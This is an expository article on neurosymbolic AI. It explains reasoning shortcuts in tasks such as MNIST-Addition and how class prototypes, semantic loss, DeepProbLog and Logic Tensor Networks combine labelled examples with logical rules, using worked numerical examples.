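# Combining class prototypes with logical background knowledge in neural networks

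## Inputs, concepts, labels and rules

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit rules. A neural network can process raw data such as photographs, but ordinary training does not guarantee that its answers will obey traffic laws or the rules of arithmetic. Rules are exact, but they apply to statements such as "the light is red", not to raw pixels. In many neurosymbolic systems, a network therefore turns the raw data into such statements, and the rules connect them to a final answer.

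A known weakness of these systems is that the network can produce the wrong statements and still arrive at the right answer. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) proposed a remedy that borrows from methods for learning from very few examples. People label a handful of inputs, and the system represents each class by a prototype, the average position of its labelled examples in the network's internal space. A small arithmetic task shows how the parts fit together and where they can go wrong.

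### Adding two handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task based on it, now called MNIST-Addition. Each training example is a pair of images labeled only with the sum of the two digits. For instance, images of a 3 and a 2 have the label 5, with no labels for the individual digits.

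The two images are the *input*. The number 5 is the *label*, the final answer the system has to produce. The digits 3 and 2 are the *concepts*, properties that the system recognizes in the images and uses to compute the label. The *background knowledge* is the rule of addition, Y = C₁ + C₂, where Y is the label and C₁ and C₂ are the two concepts. A programmer writes this rule beforehand, and training does not change it.

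Each image passes through the network's layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers. The list from a late layer is the image's *embedding*. In the digit network of Manhaeve and colleagues, the second-to-last layer has 84 outputs, so each image becomes a point in an 84-dimensional space. Prototypes depend on the distances between such points.

The final layer turns the embedding into ten scores, one for each digit. A *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the image of the 3 gets a score of 4 for the digit 3, 2 for the similar-looking 8, and 0 for the other eight digits. The probability of a 3 is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + 8), or about 0.78. Suppose the second image also has a probability of 0.78 for its correct digit, 2, and that 7 is the next most likely. The probability of the label 5 is the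 sum of the probabilities of all digit pairs that add up to 5, which is about 0.61.

A *loss* is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. This loss is 0.49 in this example and would be 0 if the system gave the label 5 a probability of 1. A *gradient step* reduces the loss by calculating its slope with respect to each adjustable number in the network (about 44,000 in this case) and changing each number slightly in the downhill direction. Training consists of many thousands of these steps.

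### Two ways of going through concepts

A system built like this is a *neurosymbolic predictor*. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a concept extractor, the network that maps inputs to concepts, and an inference layer, which maps concepts to a label that agrees with the background knowledge. Systems differ in how they use the rules in training, some only as a penalty, but all are given the rules and have to learn the concepts.

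Manhaeve and colleagues compared their system, which had the rule, with an ordinary network that took both images at once and chose among the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. Their system scored higher on test images and reached that score after a few thousand training steps, while the ordinary network improved much more slowly. A better-designed ordinary network, which applied the same layers to each image separately, closed part of the gap but was still slower and less accurate. One would expect this, since the ordinary networks had to learn addition from examples.

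Concept bottleneck models are easy to confuse with neurosymbolic predictors because they also predict concepts first and then compute the label from the concepts alone. They differ in what people supply. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained on examples that carried the input, the label and a value for every concept, and their models learned the step from concepts to label instead of taking it from a rule. Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a weight that the designer chooses. By contrast, a neurosymbolic predictor for MNIST-Addition normally receives the rule of addition and no digit labels.

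Koh and colleagues tested their models on knee x-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. The models graded arthritis from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and identified birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Their accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. The joint model got 19.9% of the birds wrong, against 17.5% for the ordinary network, but did slightly better on the x-rays.

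In the x-ray experiments, when λ was so small that the label dominated training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the final grade slightly less accurate. The concept layer's outputs were still named after the clinical concepts but no longer corresponded well to them. Since this can happen with a little concept supervision, it is unsurprising that it also happens with none.

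### Why concepts go unlabelled, and why they matter

Concepts are left unlabelled mainly because labelling them is expensive. The bird collection has 11,788 photographs with 112 attributes each, which requires about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements. These were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For the x-rays, the annotators have to be radiologists. In driving data, recording what the driver did at a junction provides the label with almost no extra work, but labelling the concepts means listing every pedestrian, sign and traffic light in every frame.

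Several later concept bottleneck models take their concept labels from language models or from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) reviews these methods and warns that labels from models such as CLIP can be unreliable for individual images. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), methods that need no annotation tend to use large concept vocabularies, which makes the resulting models harder to inspect.

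Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues say that wrong concepts do no harm when the only goal is an accurate label that complies with the rules. Wrong concepts become a problem when someone wants to use the concepts themselves.

The most obvious use of predicted concepts is explanation. A radiologist who disagrees with a grade can see which concepts led to it and correct one. In a simulation, Koh and colleagues replaced two of the predicted x-ray concepts with radiologists' values, and the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Such a correction is meaningful only if the output named "bone spur" tracks bone spurs.

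Concepts also make it possible to reuse a network. Manhaeve and colleagues trained their digit network on sums of single digits, then made a small change to the program so that the system could add three-digit numbers without further training. Accuracy dropped somewhat because errors on single digits compound, but the ordinary network, with its fixed list of 19 sums, could not generalise to longer numbers. This transfer requires the network to have learned the actual digits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed that wrong concepts which happen to produce correct sums for a few digits can fail on sums that involve other digits, and on multiplication of the same digits.

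They also give an example with higher stakes. A self-driving car has to stop for red lights and pedestrians. Its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, but this never causes a wrong decision because the car stops for both. Engineers then move the network to an ambulance, whose rules allow it to cross red lights in an emergency, so the ambulance is also allowed to drive at pedestrians. As *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) points out, such errors surface only later, in tasks that reuse the concepts.

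### Spurious features and reasoning shortcuts

The car's mistake is what researchers call a reasoning shortcut. "Shortcut" already had another meaning in machine learning, and the two meanings need to be discussed separately.

The older meaning comes from work on ordinary networks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A network trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass and fail on a cow on a beach. The grass is a *spurious feature*, which means it occurs with the class in the training data but does not define it. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of land birds and water birds, where the water in the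 background is spurious if the goal is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but relevant if the goal is to classify it by habitat.

Koh and colleagues tested this failure directly by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting each species onto its own type of scene, so that the background predicted the species during training. They then reshuffled the scenes for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the concept bottleneck models, despite full concept supervision, still misclassified between 48% and 50%. The researchers' explanation for the gap is that species share attributes, so a black wing, for example, appears against many different backgrounds in training and the background predicts it less reliably.

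A *reasoning shortcut* is a solution that fits the labels and satisfies the rules while assigning the wrong concepts to inputs. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate it with a training set of just two examples: a 2 and a 3 with the label 5, and a 4 and a 5 with the label 9. The correct assignment fits both. So does a network that classifies every 2 as a 4, every 3 as a 1, every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6:

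| Digits in the images | Digits the network assigns | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 4 and 1 | 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 and 6 | 9 |

The loss is the same for both solutions. In the earlier calculation, a probability of 0.78 for the digits 3 and 2 gave a loss of 0.49. Assigning the same 0.78 to 4 and 1 instead, with the runners-up unchanged, also gives a loss of 0.49, so gradient descent does not favor the correct digits.

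Adding more data to these two examples can remove the ambiguity. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024), MNIST-Addition has no reasoning shortcuts left once the training pairs cover every sum from 0 to 18 and the network processes the two images separately. To begin with, only two zeros add up to 0, so the network has to classify zeros correctly. The pair of a 0 and a 1, with the label 1, then determines how it must classify ones.

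The ambiguity remains in other versions of the task that leave out many combinations of digits. Processing both images together makes it worse. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a network that assigns the digits 8 and 2 to every pair of images whose digits sum to 10, whatever the images show.

A reasoning shortcut doesn't require a spurious feature. The network that classifies every 2 as a 4 may be responding to the right pen strokes but attaching the wrong digit to them. A network that relies on a spurious feature, such as the background, predicts wrong labels as soon as that feature changes, while a network with a reasoning shortcut can label any number of new test images correctly. The shortcut becomes visible only when someone inspects the concepts or changes the rules.

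The terms used in the literature do not clearly distinguish the failures. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) notes that authors use "spurious" and "shortcut" more or less as synonyms, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia describe reasoning shortcuts as exploiting "spurious correlations".

Removing a reasoning shortcut does not necessarily stop a network from confusing a digit with a feature that always appears alongside it. Suppose every 3 in the training set is on red paper. From a few images labelled 3, the network would learn which digit to assign to that group of inputs, which would remove the reasoning shortcut. But it still could not learn whether the group consists of threes or of red things, because the labelled images are also red.

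There is a plausible case for combining labelled examples with rules, at least for dealing with reasoning shortcuts. Rules alone can leave several assignments of concepts open, as the two-example training set shows. Ten labelled images, one for each digit, would identify the intended assignment, but they are a weak basis for recognising the handwriting of thousands of people. Andolfi and Giunchiglia argue that labels and rules should act on the network together, so that the labelled images establish what each concept means while the rules let the network also learn from all the inputs that have no concept labels.

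## Representing a class by its distance to a prototype

Prototypical networks represent each class by a prototype, the average of its labelled examples, and classify a new input by its distance to the prototypes. This lets a few labelled images define a concept. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, designed them for few-shot classification, in which a system must use a handful of examples per class to recognise classes it was not trained on. Retraining a whole network on five photographs of an unfamiliar animal would mostly make it memorise the photographs. A prototypical network instead stays unchanged after training and uses the five photographs only to compute a single point, the animal's prototype.

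Andolfi and Giunchiglia apply the same calculation to concepts, so a "class" below may be an animal species or the digit 3.

### From labelled examples to probabilities

Suppose a network has to tell threes from eights and turns each image into an embedding of two numbers. The *support set*, the labelled examples from which it computes prototypes, contains three images of each digit. The threes have the embeddings (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1), and the eights have (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, −1). Averaging each coordinate gives a prototype of (0, 0) for threes and (2, 0) for eights.

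A new image arrives and its embedding is (0.5, 0). Its squared distance is 0.5² = 0.25 to the first prototype and 1.5² = 2.25 to the second. The network then applies a softmax, as an ordinary output layer does, but uses minus the squared distance as the score of each class. If z is the embedding of input x and cₖ the prototype of class k, the probability is

p(k | x) = exp(−‖z − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − cⱼ‖²)

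where the sum runs over all classes. In the example, e^−0.25 is about 0.78 and e^−2.25 about 0.11, so the probability of a three is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.11), or about 0.88.

With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the squared distances, which is 2 here. If the network doubled every coordinate, the squared distances would be 1 and 9, and the probability would rise to 0.9997. A network can therefore become more confident just by spreading its embeddings out. It can also be very confident about an input that resembles nothing in the support set, because a high probability means only that one prototype is much closer than the others. An image at (−10, 0) is far from both prototypes, but its squared distances are 100 and 144, so the softmax classifies it as a three with near certainty.

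### Training in episodes

Averages are useful only if the network puts images of the same class near each other. Snell and colleagues trained for this with *episodes*, small practice versions of the few-shot task, which they adopted from an earlier method called matching networks. An episode goes like this:

1. Choose some classes at random from the training data.
2. For each class, choose a few labelled examples as the support set and some of the remaining ones as the *query set*.
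3. Embed the support examples and average them into prototypes.
4. Embed the queries, calculate the probability of the correct class for each, and average minus the logarithms of these probabilities. This is the loss.
5. Take a gradient step, discard the prototypes and begin again with other classes.

The queries must be different images from the support examples. With one support image per class, an image used as both support and query would be at distance zero from its own prototype, and the network could reduce the loss by spreading all images as far apart as possible, without learning that two different drawings show the same character. Each gradient step changes the positions of both the queries and the prototypes, because the same network produces both.

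Snell and colleagues tested this on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Given one labelled drawing of each new character, the network identified the right character out of five 98.8% of the time and out of twenty 96.0% of the time. It was less accurate on miniImageNet, a set of 100 classes of small colour photographs, where it chose correctly among five new classes 49.4% of the time with one labelled photograph per class and 68.2% with five. Guessing would give 20%, and the best earlier method in their comparison reached 60.6% with five photographs per class.

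The episodes turned out to be less important than the averages. Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, pointed out that an episode uses only the distances between queries and support examples, and ignores the distances among the queries and among the support examples. For a typical batch of 20 classes, with 5 support examples and 15 queries per class, using every pair would provide over 150% more comparisons. Networks they trained with neighbourhood component analysis, an older loss that uses every pair, beat all the episodic configurations they tried. For classifying new examples, however, assigning each one to the nearest class average still worked best of the three methods they compared.

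Both ways of training need many labels. In the Omniglot experiments, the network learned its embedding from 24,000 labelled drawings of 1,200 other characters, not counting rotated copies. A neurosymbolic predictor does not have that many labelled images. In their main digit experiment, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image per digit, so most of what the network learns about where to place other images has to come from the final labels and the rules.

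### A linear classifier with tied weights

An ordinary output layer multiplies the embedding by a vector of weights for each class and adds a number called the bias, so the score of class k is wₖ·z + bₖ. This looks quite different from measuring distances, but Snell and colleagues showed that the two are the same kind of classifier. Expanding the squared distance gives

−‖z − cₖ‖² = −‖z‖² + 2cₖ·z − ‖cₖ‖²

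The first term, −‖z‖², is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms form a linear score with weights wₖ = 2cₖ and bias bₖ = −‖cₖ‖².

In the example, the prototype (0, 0) gives threes the weights (0, 0) and a bias of 0, so their score is always 0. The prototype (2, 0) gives eights the weights (4, 0) and a bias of −4. For the embedding (0.5, 0), the score for an eight is 4 × 0.5 − 4 = −2. A softmax over 0 and −2 again gives a probability of 0.88 for a three. The two classes are equally likely where 4z₁ − 4 = 0, on the vertical line z₁ = 1 halfway between the prototypes.

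A prototypical network therefore can't draw a more complicated boundary through its embedding space than an ordinary network can. Snell and colleagues suspected that this limit does little harm, since the earlier layers can learn whatever nonlinearity the task requires.

The difference is where the weights come from. In the digit network of Manhaeve and colleagues, the final layer connects 84 numbers to ten scores using 840 weights and 10 biases, and training sets all 850. A prototypical network has no separate parameters for this layer. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) notes that all its parameters lie in the embedding function. The network's weights for the digit 4 are always twice the average embedding of the images labelled 4.

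This matters for reasoning shortcuts because an ordinary network trained only on sums can attach the name "4" to its group of twos by adjusting the last layer. A prototypical network ties the name "4" to the images labelled 4. If there is only one such image, it lies exactly on its prototype, so no other digit can receive a higher probability for that image. With several labelled fours the guarantee is weaker, because an unusual one may lie closer to another digit's prototype than to the average of its own group.

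However, only the labelled images are tied to their class's prototype. The distance formula allows a network to embed one labelled 4 in one place and every other 4 beside the prototype for 2. Whether the network embeds the unlabelled 4s near the labelled one depends on how similarly it treats images that look alike.

### Why the mean, and what it misses

With squared distances, the mean is the best summary of a class because it minimizes the total squared distance to the class's embeddings. Suppose three embeddings lie on a line at 0, 0 and 3. Their squared distances from the mean, 1, add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, while their squared distances from the median, 0, add up to 9. With ordinary distances, the median would have the smaller total, 3 compared with 4 for the mean.

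Squared Euclidean distance belongs to a family of measures called Bregman divergences, and for all of them the mean is the point with the smallest total distance to the examples. Each one starts from a smooth, bowl-shaped function φ and measures how far φ at the point z lies above its tangent at another point z′:

d(z, z′) = φ(z) − φ(z′) − ∇φ(z′)·(z − z′)

If φ(z) is the squared length ‖z‖², the divergence is ‖z − z′‖². Snell and colleagues note that the choice of divergence is also an assumption about the data. With squared Euclidean distance, the softmax gives the correct probabilities if all classes are equally common and each forms a round Gaussian cloud of the same width around its prototype.

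Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors and is not a Bregman divergence. On miniImageNet with five examples per class, prototypical networks scored 51.5% with cosine and 68.2% with squared Euclidean distance, and Snell and colleagues conjectured that the Bregman property was the main reason. Later results make this less clear. Laenen and Bertinetto improved accuracy considerably by centring all embeddings and scaling them to length 1 before classifying, which leaves only their direction. According to *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), cosine similarity is also the main reason for the best recent accuracy among networks that use prototypes of image parts. Those prototypes are not averages, so the Bregman argument doesn't apply to them. The argument explains why the mean is a suitable prototype under squared distance, but it doesn't show that squared distance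 is the best choice for every network.

A single mean also fails if a class has two separate clusters. Some people write a 7 with a bar through it and some without. Suppose the support set contains one of each, with the barred seven embedded at (3, 0) and the plain one at (−3, 0). The prototype is then (0, 0), where there may be no sevens. If the prototype for the digit 1 is at (3, 2), a new barred seven at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9 to the prototype for 7 and 4 to the prototype for 1, so the network gives it a probability of less than 1% of being a 7.

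Training can prevent this by moving the two kinds of seven together, but the result may not carry over to new classes. In *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning*, Allen, Shelhamer and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise which alphabet an Omniglot character came from, so that one class contained letters of very different shapes. Accuracy was 65.2% with one prototype per alphabet. Their method starts with the class mean and adds a new cluster at any labelled example that is too far from all the existing clusters of its class. It then compares a new input with the nearest cluster of each class, and it reached 92.0%. On miniImageNet, where a class is a single kind of object, accuracy rose only from 66.1% to 68.1%, and about half of that gain came from learning how wide the clusters should be.

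Digits are probably closer to the second case. A driving concept such as "obstacle", which could include both a parked lorry and a fallen branch, might be closer to the first.

Another way to handle separate clusters is to keep the labelled examples themselves, as *exemplars*, instead of averaging them. Matching networks apply the softmax to the distances between the new input and every stored example, then add up the shares of the examples in each class. Suppose the support set for the barred seven also has two ones, both at (3, 2). The stored seven at (3, 0) is at distance zero from the new input and outweighs both ones, so the probability of a 7 is about 0.96.

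With one labelled example per class, representing a class by its mean is identical to representing it by its exemplars. With more examples, Allen and colleagues describe the two methods as ends of a spectrum, where exemplars can fit complicated classes and means are more robust for simple ones. A mean also takes up the same space however many examples go into it, whereas a system based on exemplars has to store and search all of them.

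### Prototypes of parts

In research on explainable image classifiers, a prototype usually stands for part of an object, such as a beak, rather than a whole class, and the network learns it by gradient descent. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known model of this kind, ProtoPNet. It explains a classification by matching patches of the new photograph to similar patches of training photographs.

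Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on the same 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used, with ten prototypes for each species. The network turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each region. It calculates the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 vectors, then converts each squared distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, while a squared distance of 9 gives about 0.1. The highest of the 49 similarities becomes the prototype's score, and the final layer adds up the weighted scores for each species. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one of that species' prototypes, a head, scored 6.5 and another, a wing, scored 4.4.

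Training has three stages. First, gradient descent adjusts the prototypes along with the rest of the network. The loss includes a cluster term, which is lower when each photograph has a patch near a prototype of its own species, and a separation term, which is lower when its patches are far from the prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can look at it. The last stage retunes the final layer and pushes the weights between prototypes and other species towards zero. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same networks without prototypes, and for two of the six networks it was higher.

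*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compares ProtoPNet with two later models that vary its design. In ProtoPool, classes share prototypes from a common pool. PIPNet has no separate prototype vectors and uses the network's feature map directly as similarity scores.

Part-prototypes are harder to use in logical rules than class prototypes because they have no labels. ProtoPNet is trained on bird images labelled only by species, so none of its prototypes is labelled as a wing. Someone must inspect a prototype and decide what it shows before a rule about black wings can use it. The average of the images labelled 3, by contrast, represents the digit 3 from the start.

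Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on part-prototypes and found that seeing a match often doesn't show whether the network responded to colour, shape or texture. In one example, a model gave similarity scores of 0.96 or more to pairs of patches that may look quite different to people. Early models also tended to learn prototypes of the background. Chen and colleagues could remove many of these automatically, because the training patches closest to them came from a mixture of species. A class prototype averages embeddings of whole images and has no separate background part to remove, so it may also contain spurious features.

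### Prototypes in psychology

Psychologists were using the term "prototype" decades earlier. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated why people consider some members of a category, such as robins among birds, more typical than others. They found that typical members share more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with other categories. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* describes the theory that grew out of this work, in which people classify things by their similarity to a generic example rather than by a definition. Rival exemplar theories replace the generic example with memories of individual cases, much as matching networks do. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, was more cautious and called talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" for people's judgements of typicality, which do not by themselves show how the mind stores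 or learns a category. In a prototypical network, by contrast, the prototype is a vector that directly determines the classification. It can also be atypical, since the embedding of a badly written 3 becomes the prototype if that is the only labelled 3.

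## Putting logical rules into training

A neurosymbolic predictor can use a few labelled images to link a digit's name to a location in the embedding space, but it also has to learn from thousands of inputs for which it has only a final label and the rules. This is difficult because a rule is either true or false, while gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's weights.

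Suppose two images each show a handwritten 0 or 1 and are labeled with their sum, 1, so exactly one of them must be a 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and the second a probability of 0.6. Both round to 1, which makes the sum 2 and breaks the rule. If a small change to the weights lowers 0.6 to 0.59, the rounded prediction stays the same. The number of broken rules can change only when a probability crosses 0.5. Everywhere else its slope is zero, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

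Several methods get round this by making different parts of the problem smooth. Semantic loss and DeepProbLog use the probability that a rule holds, Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth, and CCN+ adjusts the network's outputs until they satisfy the rules. Abductive learning instead leaves the rules as they are and uses them to infer concept labels.

### Adding up the assignments a rule allows

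Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output as the bias of a separate coin and calculate how likely the tossed coins are to satisfy the rule. The two images have four possible outcomes:

| First image | Second image | Probability | Sum is 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | yes |
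| 0 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | no |

The rule holds with probability 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44. The *semantic loss* is minus the logarithm of this, or about 0.82. In general, if pᵢ is the predicted probability that concept i is true and K is the rule, the loss is

−log Σ_{c satisfies K} ∏_{i: cᵢ = 1} pᵢ ∏_{i: cᵢ = 0} (1 − pᵢ)

where the sum runs over every assignment c of zeros and ones that satisfies K.

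Unlike the number of broken rules, this loss has a useful slope. If the two probabilities are p and q, the rule holds with probability p + q − 2pq. The slope of this probability is 1 − 2q = −0.2 with respect to p and 1 − 2p = −0.6 with respect to q. Dividing by its current value, 0.44, and changing the sign gives the slopes of the loss, 0.45 and 1.36. Gradient descent therefore lowers both p and q, with q falling three times as fast. If it could adjust them directly, a step of size 0.1 would take them to about 0.75 and 0.46, and the probability of satisfying the rule would rise to 0.52. Once q is below 0.5, the slope for p changes sign, so training raises p and keeps lowering q until they reach 1 and 0.

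This calculation does not depend on what the images show. If the first image is really a 0 and the second a 1, the same starting probabilities still push the network towards the wrong answer. Starting from 0.6 and 0.8 would lead to the opposite result. The rule reinforces whichever permitted assignment the network already rates higher, and only other training examples, which share the same weights, can correct a mistake.

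In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's formula, the gradient for each output depends on the gap between its predicted probability and its probability given that the rule holds. If exactly one image is a 1, it is the first with probability 0.32 / 0.44, or 0.73, and the second with probability 0.27. Training therefore moves the first prediction from 0.8 towards 0.73 and the second from 0.6 towards 0.27, and both targets shift as the predictions change.

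Xu and colleagues derived the loss from a list of requirements and proved that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets them all. One requirement is that a stricter rule never has a lower loss, so two formulas with the same logical meaning always have the same loss.

The semantic loss is one term, with an adjustable weight, in a larger training loss. Xu and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using only the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. However, a penalty that discourages uncertain predictions without any logic reached 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from making the network's predictions on the unlabelled images more certain.

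The rule helped more in a task with a complicated output, finding the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. An ordinary network marked 86% of the connections correctly, but its choices formed a valid path only 7% of the time. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of valid paths to 70% and the share of exactly correct answers from 6% to 29%. Accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, to 83%.

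The full sum has up to 2ⁿ terms for n yes-or-no concepts. Xu and colleagues avoid this by compiling the rule into a circuit of ANDs and ORs, then replacing AND with multiplication and OR with addition. For the two images, the circuit is "first and not second, or second and not first", which becomes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. The replacement works only if the inputs to an AND share no concepts and the inputs to an OR cannot be true together. Applying it directly to "at least one, and not both" would give 1.4 × 0.52 = 0.73, which is wrong. Once the rule is compiled into a suitable circuit, calculating the loss and its gradient takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

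### The same sum inside a programming language

Manhaeve and colleagues built DeepProbLog on ProbLog, a language for logical rules about uncertain facts. In a standard ProbLog example, a burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2. Either one sets off an alarm, and Mary, who has a probability of 0.5 of hearing it, then calls. ProbLog adds up the probabilities of all combinations of facts in which Mary calls, which gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14. DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of the probabilities, such as those of the ten digits an image might show. The probability of a label y for an input x is then

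p(y | x) = Σ_{c: (c, y) satisfies K} ∏ⱼ p(cⱼ | x)

where the sum runs over the concept assignments that imply y, as in the earlier calculation for MNIST-Addition.

During training, each node of the compiled circuit carries a probability and its slopes. The system adds the slopes at an addition and applies the product rule at a multiplication. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player tosses two coins, draws a ball and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. A network receives pictures of the coins but learns only from wins and losses. Suppose it assigns heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and half the balls are red. The player wins with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. The slope is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the first coin and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the second. After a win, training raises both probabilities of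 heads, even if the player won only because of the ball.

The example with two images also works as a DeepProbLog program. The label 1 has probability 0.44, and the training loss is 0.82, the same as the semantic loss. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, point out that DeepProbLog and the semantic loss have the same effect on the concept network in general. The loss reaches its minimum whenever the network puts all its probability on assignments that fit the rule and the label. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) notes that several ways of matching concepts to labels may meet this condition.

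The methods differ in the rules they accept. According to *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024), semantic loss works only with propositional logic, in which a rule concerns a fixed list of yes-or-no statements. DeepProbLog uses first-order logic, in which one rule with variables can cover any number of images. It is a full programming language, so Manhaeve and colleagues could write a sorting program and have a network learn only when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of up to six numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 without error.

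The advantage over an ordinary network depends on the task. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks whose labels indicated only whether some hidden concepts satisfied a formula. DeepProbLog beat an ordinary network when the formula was moderately restrictive, but the two did about equally well when the formula excluded very little or almost everything. The gap also closed as both networks grew deeper, which suggests that a larger network can partly make up for not having the rule.

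### Degrees of truth

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) takes a different approach and gives every formula a truth value between 0 and 1. The network supplies the truth values of basic statements, such as "this image shows a 1". Arithmetic operations then combine them. For truth values a and b, the recommended choice is:

- NOT a = 1 − a
- a AND b = ab
- a OR b = a + b − ab
- a IMPLIES b = 1 − a + ab

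A statement about all the objects in a batch needs a way to combine many truth values a₁, …, aₙ into one. For "for all", *Logic Tensor Networks* uses

1 − ((1/n) Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^r)^(1/r)

where r is a number of at least 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose a rule has truth values of 1, 0.9 and 0.2 for three images. If r is 1, the result is their average, 0.7. If r is 2, it is about 0.53, and as r grows it approaches 0.2, the lowest of the three. A large r therefore makes training concentrate on the worst violations, which may include mislabelled examples. *logLTN* (2023) describes another option, in which "for all" is the product of the truth values. The product is 0.18 here, and for a thousand images with a truth value of 0.99 it would be less than 0.0001.

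Training raises the truth value of the rules. Since the truth values are ordinary numbers, the system can calculate gradients without adding up all possible assignments. But the result depends on how the programmer writes the rule. With truth values of 0.8 and 0.6 for the two images, "at least one, and not both" is 0.92 × 0.52, or about 0.48. The logically equivalent "first and not second, or second and not first" is 0.32 + 0.12 − 0.32 × 0.12, or about 0.40. Neither equals the actual probability of 0.44. The second value is too low because the OR formula subtracts an overlap between two cases that cannot occur together.

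Xu and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem when they wrote the exactly-one rule in a similar graded logic. One reasonable encoding had a truth value of 1 whatever the network predicted, so the network could learn nothing from it.

Some operators also have slopes that cause problems in training. If a and b are both 0, "a AND b" is completely false, but its slope is zero in both directions. *Logic Tensor Networks* fixes this by replacing each truth value a with (1 − ε)a + ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. Implication has a different problem. If "pedestrian" has a truth value of 0.9 and "stop" has 0.3, "pedestrian IMPLIES stop" is 0.37. Its slope is 0.9 for "stop" but −0.7 for "pedestrian", so training on this rule alone makes the network more likely to stop and less likely to detect pedestrians.

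*sLTN* (2026) extends the method so that designers can choose the operator for each connective and each kind of quantifier separately. The framework can take the truth values of basic statements from any function that returns a number between 0 and 1, including one based on the distance to a prototype.

### Correcting outputs and inferring concept labels

Giunchiglia and three colleagues published CCN+ in 2024. It adds a layer after the network that changes the outputs to satisfy the rules. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes CCN+ as clamping each prediction into an interval that agrees with the rules.

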